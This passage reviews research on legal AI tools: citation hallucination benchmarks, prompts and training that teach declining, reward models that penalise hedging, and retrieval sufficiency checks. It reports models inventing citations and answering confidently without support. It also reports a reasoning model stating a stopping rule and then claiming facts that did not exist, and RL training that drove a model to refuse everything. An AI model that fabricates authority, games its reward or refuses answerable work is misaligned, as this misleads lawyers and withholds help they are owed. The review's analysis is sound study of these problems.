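| Decide whether a named case is the right one, and correct it if not | 6,377 | 67.04 | 96.07 (Mistral-7B) |

The first two tasks use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's citations that are in the answer key) with recall (the share of the key that the model found). Real, relevant cases lower the score if they aren't in the key, so a score of 6.80 doesn't mean that 93% of the citations were invented. For one question, about authority on the warrantless search of a car passenger in New Jersey, the key contains more than a dozen citations from a single opinion. A competent lawyer could answer with good cases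 that aren't mentioned in that opinion. The key also identifies some Supreme Court decisions by their page in one reporter, so by the stated matching rule, the same decision cited to a different reporter would count as wrong.

Even so, the scores are very low, and neither size nor legal training helped much. Llama 3.1 scored 3.82 on the first task with 70 billion parameters and 1.47 with 8 billion. SaulLM-54B, a model trained on legal text, scored 3.77.

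The benchmark's own grading partly illustrates the problem Kalai and colleagues describe. On the case-naming task, a wrong case earns two points out of five and a non-answer earns none, so a model that always named a wrong case would score 40 out of 100 and one that always declined would score zero. Eighteen of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44. The error-finding task has a similar flaw, because a model that claimed an error every time and never found the right correction would also score 40. Sixteen models scored between 41 and 48, so their higher marks on this task are poor evidence that they can check citations.

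### What the Misleading Answer Rate hides

Chen and colleagues also report a Misleading Answer Rate for the two listing tasks and the case-naming task. It covers only responses that score 40 or less:

Misleading Answer Rate = (low-scoring responses that name a citation or case) / (all low-scoring responses).

When these models failed, they nearly always gave an answer instead of declining. The rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89.24% for the other, GPT-5 mini. The system prompt may have contributed, since its instructions were to act as a legal research expert and list the relevant citations directly.

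The rate leaves out the questions a model answered well, so it doesn't show how often the model misleads its user. Suppose tool A answers 90 of 100 questions well and names a wrong case for the other ten, giving it a rate of 100%. Tool B answers none well, names a wrong case for 80 and declines 20, giving it a rate of 80%. Tool B looks better by this measure, even though it named eight times as many wrong cases.

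A correct response can also count as misleading. If an opinion cites 20 authorities and a model lists five of them and nothing else, its F1 score is exactly 40, so the response falls into the low-scoring group. Listing a real, relevant case that the opinion did not cite also lowers the score. Chen and colleagues had reviewers sort a sample of unlisted citations into four groups, from nonexistent authorities to real and potentially relevant ones, but they do not report how many fell into each. The rate of misleading responses therefore doesn't measure how often models fabricate citations.

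### Telling a model not to guess

Older models hardly ever abstained when they weren't instructed to. Dahl and colleagues asked four models whether real cases existed, and none declined any question when the prompt contained no worked examples. The models declined at most 0.2% of the time when asked whether a court had affirmed or reversed. But many of the models declined requests for a quotation.

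Chen and colleagues tested whether an instruction would change this. They ran three open models on all 9,798 listing questions, once with the original prompt and once with an added instruction not to guess when uncertain of the exact citation. Instead, the model was to say that it could not verify the citation and explain the legal issue without inventing case names.

| Model | Misleading Answer Rate, original prompt | With the instruction | Change in points | Share declined with the instruction |
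|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% | −19.9 | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 98.3% | −1.7 | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 62.7% | −37.3 | 37.3% |

The instruction did not increase correct citations. The share of correct responses was 0.1% or less for every model under both prompts. Nearly every response was either misleading or an abstention, so the whole improvement came from the abstentions shown in the last column. A different model graded this experiment, so these rates are not comparable with those for the 21 models.

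These three models gave almost no correct citations, so the best policy for them was to decline every question. If each misleading answer counts as wrong and k is 5, the instruction cuts Llama's penalty per 100 questions from 500 to about 351, but declining everything would cut it to 100. With so few correct citations, the experiment also can't show whether the instruction makes a model decline the right questions. Testing this would require a model that gets a fair share of citations right, so that researchers could count how many correct ones it withheld.

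### Permission to leave out the article number

*Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, August 2026) tested four models on 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar examination. The prompt asked for reasoning but not for citations, yet the models named a specific statutory article in 71% to 96% of their answers on civil law.

Many of those citations were to the wrong provision. On one civil-law question, Gemma chose the right answer in all five runs and gave 15 citations, some of them repeated, but never cited Article 1146, which governs the point. Across the civil-law questions, between 33% and 63% of responses gave the right answer without citing the governing provision. Some of these responses cited nothing, and Liao warns that strict matching can also reject a relevant alternative provision.

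Liao then added one sentence to the prompt that allowed the model to reason without naming an article if it was unsure of the number. The table gives the results for civil law. The last column comes from a separate test in which the models had up to three attempts to name the governing provision.

| Model | Named an article, original prompt | With permission to omit | Answer accuracy, before and after | Found the provision when asked |
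|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.7% | 5.3% | 71.3%, 71.5% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.5% | 5.1% | 42.5%, 42.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.7% | 4.9% | 37.1%, 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 96.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.4% | 42.4% |

In three of the models, most of the article numbers disappeared and the answers were about as accurate as before. The models still cited articles about as often as they could find the right one when asked, and Qwen, which found the right article most often, kept the most citations. One would expect this if the permission led the models to drop their lowest-confidence citations. But Liao measured only whether an article number appeared after the change, not whether it was the right one, so the match could be a coincidence.

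In the three models that almost stopped naming articles, 85.7% of the answers without an article number still invoked the law in general terms, with phrases such as "under the Civil Code". Such a phrase contains no false number, but it gives a lawyer nothing to check and suggests that support exists. Liao's sentence only let the model leave the number out, which may explain the vague wording. Chen and colleagues told the model to say that it could not verify the citation. A research tool's prompt should likewise require a marker wherever an authority is missing.

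A model's admission of uncertainty can also have little effect on its later answers. When Liao asked GPT-4o-mini to recite each of the civil-law provisions, every response expressed uncertainty about the text. With the original prompt, nine out of ten of its answers still named articles.

### Told to stop when there is no argument

An instruction can also state exactly when to stop. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (May 2025), Zhang, Gray and colleagues asked eight models to write three-part arguments about trade secrets. The plaintiff compares the current case to a precedent, the defendant distinguishes that precedent and cites another, and the plaintiff replies. Each case was a list of standard facts, such as "security measures" or "agreed not to disclose". If the current case shared no facts with a precedent, the model was supposed to output a set phrase and stop.

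In 30 sets of cases there was no common fact, so the models should always have stopped. GPT-4o did so in 26 of the 30, Qwen's QwQ-32B in 17, Llama 4 Maverick in 15, a DeepSeek reasoning model in seven and Llama 3 70B in one. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3 8B never stopped. Altogether, the models followed the instruction in 66 of 240 attempts.

Most of the facts in the resulting arguments were real. GPT-4o, for instance, failed mainly by listing real facts of the current case that the precedent did not share. In a brief, this error would be closer to a misgrounded citation than to an invented one.

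Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, tried two ways of improving on this with four of the same models and 90 impossible sets. First, they used a more detailed prompt that told the model to reason step by step and abstain if an argument had no basis. With this prompt, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout never abstained, Llama 4 Maverick abstained 11% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 18%. Second, they added an agent that compared each draft with the listed facts and ended the process if there was no valid argument. This raised the rates to 13% for GPT-4o, 42% for Scout, 88% for Maverick and 27% for GPT-4o-mini.

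The checking agent stopped 73% to 92% of arguments in which the facts overlapped but each precedent had gone the wrong way for the side citing it, while the detailed prompt alone stopped at most 9%. The agent does not seem to have blocked many good arguments, since drafts in the arguable cases still used 89% to 97% of the facts supplied.

GPT-4o stopped in 87% of the impossible cases in the first study, but in none of those in the second study when given the detailed prompt. The studies used different prompts and different numbers of facts per case, so the cause is unclear. But a developer who tests an instruction with one prompt can't assume that it will work with another. When a rule is as simple as "stop if the lists share nothing", ordinary software can apply it without relying on the model.

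### Reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, identify unanswerable questions less often than other models do. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, none of them specifically about law. A typical question gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. A legal question has the same defect if it asks for a filing deadline without naming the state.

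To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training emphasises, and often made up information missing from the question. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but its abstention generally stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

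Another comparison comes close to the experiment that Kalai and colleagues' argument lacks. The developers of the Tülu 3 model family released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question as the model learned from example answers and then from people's preferences. It fell after the final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only correct answers teaches a model to answer when it should abstain, although the stages also differed in their training questions.

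All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 24% figure should not be applied to the models of late 2026. Reasoning models also did not do worse in every test from that period. In the trade secret study, QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek model ranked second and fourth of eight at stopping when told to. That study did not include the ordinary models they were built from, so it can't show whether reasoning training helped or hurt them.

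On AbstentionBench, reasoning and ordinary models both abstained more often with a system prompt that described when not to answer, and unnecessary abstentions rose little. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps and then gave a definite answer. In the trade secret study, the DeepSeek model wrote that it should stop if the cases had no facts in common, then claimed two common facts that did not exist. A research tool could look for such doubts before showing a citation, but it would also raise false alarms. On AbstentionBench, counting doubts in the reasoning as abstentions flagged more questions that the model should have answered.

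## Training a model to decline when evidence is missing

An instruction to decline works only while it is in the prompt, and its effect varies with the wording. Training can make declining part of a model's ordinary behaviour. Developers either train the model to favour the better of two replies, or let it answer questions and reward it according to the outcome.

### Preference pairs and reward models

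In preference training, a person or another model compares two replies to the same question and marks the better one. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which scores replies. They then train the assistant to write replies with high scores.

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For each pair, it reduces the quantity

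loss = −ln σ(β[ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b))]).

Here a is the preferred reply and b is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a reply, given the question and any retrieved passages, and π₀ is the probability assigned by a copy of the model frozen before training. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

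Suppose a is "The passages do not settle this point" and b is an invented holding. Before training, π equals π₀, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training makes the refusal ten times as likely and the invented holding a tenth as likely, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.49.

Preference training can teach a model to decline only if raters prefer the refusal when evidence is missing, and in ordinary preference data they seldom do. Most questions in general collections probably have answers, and a rater in a hurry can't tell that a fluent answer lacks support. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that raters in older datasets gave lower ratings to answers that expressed doubt, although they did not favour emphatic certainty.

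Newer reward models have a similar bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

Reward models can score outright refusals below unsupported answers. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested the specialist reward model Skywork-Reward-8B on ContextualJudgeBench, a general collection of reply pairs. When the retrieved passages did not contain the answer, the model scored the refusal above the unsupported answer in only 2% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

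### LegalRewardBench

Franzone and colleagues then built a legal collection, LegalRewardBench, in which refusal is the preferred response whenever the evidence is missing. They started from 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia, from an existing test called Legal RAG Bench. Each came with a supporting passage and a reference answer.

The researchers paired each question with six sets of ten passages. Three sets contained the supporting passage and nine distractors. The other three contained only distractors and left out everything from the same topic in the source book, so that a neighbouring passage could not supply the answer. Within each group of three, the researchers chose one set of distractors at random, one by keyword search and one by a search for similar meaning. Four open models answered every question with every set, which produced 2,400 replies.

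Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the replies, and a fixed order of preference turned the labels into pairs. When the supporting passage was present, the order was:

1. An attempted answer beats a refusal.
2. Between two answers, the one with better support in the passages wins.
3. If their support is equal, an answer that agrees with the reference beats one that does not.
4. If they are still level, a complete answer beats an incomplete one.

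When the supporting passage was absent, a refusal beat any answer, and no other difference between replies mattered. A reply that called the passages insufficient but still gave an answer counted as an answer. Comparing the four replies in each cell gave 3,600 comparisons, of which 1,220 had a winner.

| What decided the pair | Winner | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer or refusal, passage present | Answer | 610 |
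| Answer or refusal, passage absent | Refusal | 347 |
| Support in the passages | Better-supported answer | 169 |
| Agreement with the reference answer | Correct answer | 56 |
| Completeness | Complete answer | 38 |

The order has a serious drawback for legal research. It ranks even a wrong or unsupported answer above a refusal when the passage is present, which implies a cost ratio k below 1. It also ranks support above correctness, so a wrong answer that the passages seem to support is preferred to a right answer with an unsupported side remark.

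When the supporting passage was missing, the four models correctly declined 95% of the time with random distractors, but only about 74% of the time when either search method had chosen the distractors. Real search results are more like the distractors chosen by search. When the supporting passage was present, the models still did not attempt an answer about a quarter of the time.

### Results and the problem of length

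Franzone and colleagues used DPO to train small open models as judges of other models' replies. Each judge scores a reply by the average log-probability of the reply's tokens, and it is right about a pair of replies if it scores the preferred one higher. The table gives the share of LegalRewardBench pairs that each judge got right.

| Training data | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
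| General pairs (ContextualJudgeBench) | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Legal pairs | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| General and legal pairs | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Legal pairs, rewritten to balance length | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| General pairs and rewritten legal pairs | 81.4% | 84.9% |

The original legal pairs helped very little, apparently because the refusals averaged about 11 tokens and the answers they competed with about 100. DPO adds up log-probabilities over a whole reply, which favours short text. If every token has a probability of 0.7, a 12-token refusal scores −4.3 and a 104-token answer scores −37.1. This favours refusal, which is correct only when the passage is missing.

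The researchers therefore had Ministral-8B rewrite the short replies. It turned preferred refusals into two or three sentences explaining why the passages were insufficient and which sources would help, a good format for a research tool's refusals too. It replaced rejected refusals with confident answers written from general knowledge. Training on these pairs together with the general ones produced the best result, a gain of 25.6 points for Ministral-8B.

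But the rewriting also changed what the benchmark measures. It removed the losing refusals, so nearly every remaining refusal is the winning response, and a judge that always favoured refusals would lose few points. The score of 84.9% is therefore weak evidence about needless refusals. The general pairs do test for them, with reassuring results. After training, Ministral-8B preferred the answer in 93% of pairs when the evidence was present, and the refusal in 78% when it was missing, up from 30%.

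Some of the gain may also come from writing style, because the same model rewrote replies in both the training and test pairs. Fein and colleagues found that reward models react to the styles of particular language models.

The judges did less well on completeness. In 55% of the 40 errors reviewed manually on the general pairs, they preferred a short reply to one that included the exceptions and qualifications. In legal work, judges with that preference could reward an answer for leaving out the exception that decides the case.

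### From Victoria to American law

The researchers also tested the judges on American law. On 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, training raised Ministral-8B's accuracy by 16.2 points, from 54.2% to 70.4%. The untrained model had answered "yes" almost every time, so it got 100% of the "yes" questions right but only 0.3% of the "no" questions. After training, it got 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions right. Two Qwen models gained less than three points each. On 117 bar examination questions, Ministral-8B gained 4.3 points, or only five questions.

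In both American tests, the judge had the relevant passage and chose between a right and a wrong conclusion. The results are some evidence that careful reading of a source carries over between jurisdictions. They don't show whether abstention does, because neither test included a refusal.

These experiments all test a judge that compares two finished replies. Franzone and colleagues did not check whether the trained models write better answers, or whether an assistant trained with those models' scores declines at the right times. A research tool could use such a judge to choose between several drafts, including a refusal, but the score only ranks the drafts, so the developer would still need a calibrated probability to apply a threshold. No lawyer checked the labels, although relabelling by three other models left 91.7% of the pairs unchanged.

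### Rewards for right, declined and wrong answers

In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question several times, a program or another model grades each reply, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Kalai and colleagues argued that grading doesn't encourage a model to decline if a refusal scores no higher than a wrong answer.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used three rewards: +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. When Llama 3.1 8B was tested on general-knowledge questions with retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. With only two rewards, the model got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, and almost never declined.

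The three rewards imply a threshold. If a right answer earns 1, declining earns d and a wrong answer earns −λ, answering pays on average when

p > (d + λ)/(1 + λ).

With d = 0 this is λ/(1 + λ), which matches Chow's rule when λ = k − 1. A developer who wants k = 5 would therefore set λ to 4. Wei and colleagues kept λ at 1 and tried three values of d. The last column applies k = 5 to their results, counting every refusal as one review.

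| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Right | Declined | Wrong | Cost per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 150 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 121 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 113 |

The researchers judged 0 the best setting because their score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. For a lawyer with k = 5, +0.5 would have been better.

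Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty instead. On competition mathematics problems, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 cut a small Qwen model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while refusals rose from almost none to 34%. They also trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt, but its refusal rate changed by only 8 percentage points over the same range. A vendor using this method would therefore need several models to serve users with different values of k.

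### How a model learns to decline everything

Suppose each of a tool's citations is 90% likely to be right. Its developer sets the reward for a right citation at 1 and, to be safe, the penalty for a wrong one at 20. Citing then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, while declining earns 0, so the best policy is never to cite anything. With a penalty of 4, citing earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 on average, so the best policy is to cite.

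Mohamadi and colleagues saw this outcome on logic puzzles, where the model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up declining every puzzle. Declining everything scores 0, but the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 when scored with a penalty of 20. Something in the training process had therefore stopped the first model from finding a better policy under its own reward.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, describe how this can happen even with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. The usual training method compares each reply with the others in its group:

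advantage = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, giving seven wrong answers that each score −1 and one refusal that scores 0. The mean reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the refusal has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has one of −0.38. Training on these advantages makes refusals more likely. Early on, most of what the model learns about declining comes from groups like this, and it can start refusing questions it could have learned to answer. Once all eight responses are refusals, every reward equals the mean, so the model has nothing to learn from and keeps refusing. In one run, Llama 3.1 8B quickly reached 100% refusals.

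One training method scores the model's replies in groups. If any reply in a group is right, refusals and wrong answers both receive −1. If none is right, a refusal receives +1. In the first stage, declining earns no credit on half the questions, so that the model learns what it can answer before it learns when to decline.

On a set of general-knowledge questions, a model trained with Gao and colleagues' method answered 42.7% correctly, declined 40.6% and got 16.7% wrong. With fixed rewards, it answered 34.9% correctly, declined 53.6% and got 11.5% wrong. Gao and colleagues count this as an improvement, but if a wrong answer is penalized five times as heavily as a refusal (k = 5), the fixed rewards do better, with a total penalty of 111 per 100 questions against 124. Their method also penalizes the model for declining any question that it gets right once in eight attempts, a standard far too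 permissive for legal citations.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also reward the model for stating its confidence accurately and leave the threshold until later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, with the reward

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

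A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence, but it can reward a model for giving up on hard questions. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on questions from which they had removed none, some or all of the relevant paragraphs. The model trained with it had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone, and was about as accurate (62.1% against 63.0%). However, its confidence was only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.69). On other kinds of question its calibration error rose to 0.21, so a law firm would need to check the calibration on its own work.

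A single model of this type can serve users with different thresholds, but Mohamadi and colleagues found that models trained for a particular penalty scored higher whenever wrong answers were penalized.

### AbstentionOPSD and the payphone problem

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often detect that information is missing but answer anyway. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) tried to correct this with a single training question about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The question includes the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the rate before it.

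The method uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher never changes and has a prompt with the instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if not. The student gets no such instruction. In each of ten updates, the student generates 32 replies to the payphone question, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Nobody has to supply an answer or label the question as unanswerable.

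Li and Gu tested the result on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science.

| Model | Declined unanswerable questions: original | With the instruction only | After training | Answerable questions right, before and after | Answerable questions declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% | 69.6% | 64.1% | 84.7%, 83.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% | 74.8% | 86.1% | 90.6%, 87.1% | 3.2% |
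| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 78.7% | 85.9% | 92.1%, 89.1% | 2.6% |

For the two larger models, training on one question worked better than either the instruction or training on 1,120 varied questions, but for the smallest model, the instruction alone worked better. The choice of question also mattered, since adding the missing rate to the payphone problem removed the benefit, and two intricate puzzles with missing information gave almost none.

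Training seems to have changed how the model responds to missing information more than its ability to detect it. Before training, Qwen3-4B pointed out the missing information in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but it still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases. After training, it did so in 4.5%. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations could separate answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training.

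In legal research, the closest equivalent is a question that omits a necessary fact, such as the state. An invented citation is usually a different problem, because the question is complete but the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. Li and Gu warn that their method needs a teacher that already detects the uncertainty, so it may not stop the model from confidently producing a false case name.

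## When a search of cases, statutes or regulations finds no answer

A tool that searches before it writes has to decide whether what it found is enough. If the passages settle the question, the tool should answer. If they fall short because the search missed a document in the collection, it should search again. If the collection holds no answer, it should stop and report what it searched.

The last two situations are hard to tell apart because a search engine that ranks by similarity returns the closest passages it has, however weak the match. The tool therefore rarely gets an empty list, and usually gets passages that share the question's vocabulary but don't answer it.

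### Checking one regulated duty

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. Passages are insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding a passage about Ali's train to Marseille settles the question. The check requires only the question and the passages, so a tool can run it without knowing the right answer.

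Suppose a mortgage broker with records on 3,000 consumers suffered a data breach in March 2023, and someone asks whether the Safeguards Rule required the broker to have a written incident response plan at the time. The Rule is a US Federal Trade Commission regulation on how certain financial companies protect customer information.

A search for those words finds section 314.4(h), which requires companies to establish such a plan. A model that reads only this passage will probably answer yes, with a real citation and an accurate quotation. The right answer is no, for two separate reasons. Section 314.5 delayed the requirement until 9 June 2023, and section 314.6 exempts companies that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers.

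In their prompt, Joren and colleagues give the checking model the date of the question and ask it to list the smaller questions the answer depends on, including any hidden assumptions. The model answers each of these questions, then labels the passages sufficient or insufficient.

1. Set the date to March 2023.
2. List the smaller questions. Does the Rule cover mortgage brokers? Does it call for a written plan? Did that requirement apply in March 2023? Does any exemption fit a company with 3,000 consumers?
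3. Answer them from the passages alone. Section 314.4(h) answers only the second.
4. Label the passages insufficient and search for the other three points.
5. Check again. If a point is still open, name it in the reply.

The further search in steps 4 and 5 is an extension that Joren and colleagues mention but did not test.

The result depends on the list in step 2. If the model doesn't ask about dates and exemptions, section 314.4(h) passes. Under the definition it arguably should, because "yes" is a plausible answer to draw from it. The definition deliberately allows for passages that contain a wrong answer, so a repealed section can count as sufficient for a question about current law. A legal tool therefore needs some standing questions of its own.

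| Gap | How it could spoil the answer about the broker |
|---|---|
| Rule not yet in force | Section 314.4(h) was part of the regulation from January 2022, well before it applied |
| Amended version | An earlier text of section 314.5 gave the starting date as 9 December 2022 |
| Exemption in another part | The exemption for small companies is in section 314.6, two sections after the duty |
| Guidance mistaken for law | The Commission's guide for businesses summarises the Rule, but the duty comes from the Rule |
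| Wrong jurisdiction | New York has its own cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, with different exemptions |

*Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that rulebooks routinely state an obligation in one place and its conditions in another. That makes it risky to check passages one at a time. One of the checkers in *Sufficient Context* could read only short texts, so the researchers split the material into chunks of 1,600 tokens and counted the whole set as sufficient if any chunk looked sufficient. A chunk containing only the obligation could pass such a check. A legal tool should first gather the definitions, starting dates and exemptions that go with an obligation, then check them together.

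The best checker, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult sets. The published scores imply that it wrongly passed about four insufficient sets and failed about four sufficient ones. The questions tested general knowledge, so accuracy on regulations could be quite different.

### Answers from insufficient passages

Joren and colleagues also recorded what five models did with the sets that people had labelled insufficient. All five models date from 2024, so the figures are outdated, but they show the behaviour the check is meant to prevent.

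| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

Giving a model retrieved passages can make it less likely to decline a question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Joren and colleagues suspect that any material on the topic raises a model's confidence, whether or not it contains the answer.

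Joren and colleagues advise against having a tool decline whenever the check fails, because models often get the answer right anyway. On three larger test sets, the strongest models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages, partly through knowledge from training and partly through lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. The researchers instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence and set a threshold on the result, which raised accuracy among the answered questions by 2% to 10%.

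For legal research, declining whenever the passages are insufficient has more to recommend it, because a right answer that the passages don't support leaves the lawyer with nothing to cite. The costs in the table also support this rule. If every gap requires one review, declining all the insufficient sets has a lower total cost than letting GPT-4o answer once the cost ratio k exceeds 2.5. For the other four models, the break-even point is 1.4 or lower.

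### When more searching makes it worse

If the first search fails, the obvious remedy is to search again. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a question can't be answered. They gave nine models 1,188 general-knowledge questions, about half of them unanswerable, first without a search tool and then with up to ten searches per question. The unanswerable questions were about the future, had a false premise, or left out a necessary detail. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state.

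Search raised the share of answerable questions that the models got right from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions that they declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average. With or without search, the models were least likely to decline questions with missing details. They declined 27.7% of these without search and 22.0% with it.

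The content of the search results mattered much more than the act of searching. For six of the models, Xie and colleagues sorted the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. The models declined to answer 16% to 20% of the time when all the documents seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them indicated there was none. These two groups contained different questions, which may explain part of the difference. Only 13% to 22% of the documents the searches returned indicated that there was no answer.

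Law reports probably have the same shortage, since courts seldom write about disputes that nobody has brought to them. But judges sometimes state that they need not decide a point, or that it is one of first impression. A tool could search separately for such statements. In the commuting example, a Sixth Circuit opinion that expressly left the question open would justify reporting a gap far better than ten cases about disability or travel that come close to the question but don't answer it.

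In a comparison of six models, telling them in the prompt that they could decline to answer raised refusals of unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 60.2%, while correct answers to the other questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding artificial documents about the missing answers to the collection raised refusals only to 53.8%. Limiting the number of searches may also help, since OpenAI's o4-mini stopped gaining correct answers after about seven searches while its refusal rate kept falling.

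GPT-4o-mini also became less likely to decline an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones in the same conversation. A lawyer who has had several good answers in a session should perhaps check the next one more carefully.

### Legal RAG Bench

Some search models are much more likely than others to miss a legal passage that is in the collection. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) measured this with 100 questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia, and 4,876 passages from a guide for judges. Each question has one labelled supporting passage and is deliberately worded differently from it.

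The experiment paired three embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a search can compare meanings, with two models that wrote the answers. In the table, "unsupported" means the retrieved passages did not support the answer, whether or not it was right.

| Embedding model | Labelled passage found | Correct: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct: GPT-5.2 | Unsupported: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unsupported: GPT-5.2 |
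|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 93% | 5% | 3% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% | 76% | 4% | 13% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 73% | 8% | 18% |

Butler and Butler conclude that search quality limits how well many legal tools can perform, and the correctness figures support this. Replacing Kanon 2 with either of the other search models lowered correctness by at least 17 points, while changing the writing model made a difference of at most two. They also conclude that failed searches trigger many hallucinations. The results for GPT-5.2 fit that conclusion, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave almost as many unsupported answers with the best search model as with the others. Butler and Butler founded the company that makes Kanon 2, and GPT-5.2 graded all the answers, including its own.

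The chance that a failed search missed an answer in the collection depends on these rates. Suppose that a collection can answer 800 of 1,000 questions and that the tool always detects when the passages it retrieves don't answer the question. If the search finds the right passage 86% of the time, it will miss 112 of the 800. Adding the 200 unanswerable questions gives 312 failed searches, and the collection holds the answer in 36% of them. At 53%, there are 576 failed searches, and the collection holds the answer in 65% of them. Rewording the search and trying again before reporting that nothing was found is therefore much more worthwhile at the lower rate.

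Those percentages are probably too pessimistic, because an unlabelled passage can also answer a question. With Gemini Embedding 001, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 75 questions correctly even though the search found only 53 of the labelled passages.

The benchmark can't show whether a tool declines to answer at the right time. Every question has an answer in the collection, and a reply counts as correct only if it implies the reference answer. A tool that reports a failed search therefore gets no more credit for correctness than one that confidently states the wrong rule.

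### Filtering by version and place

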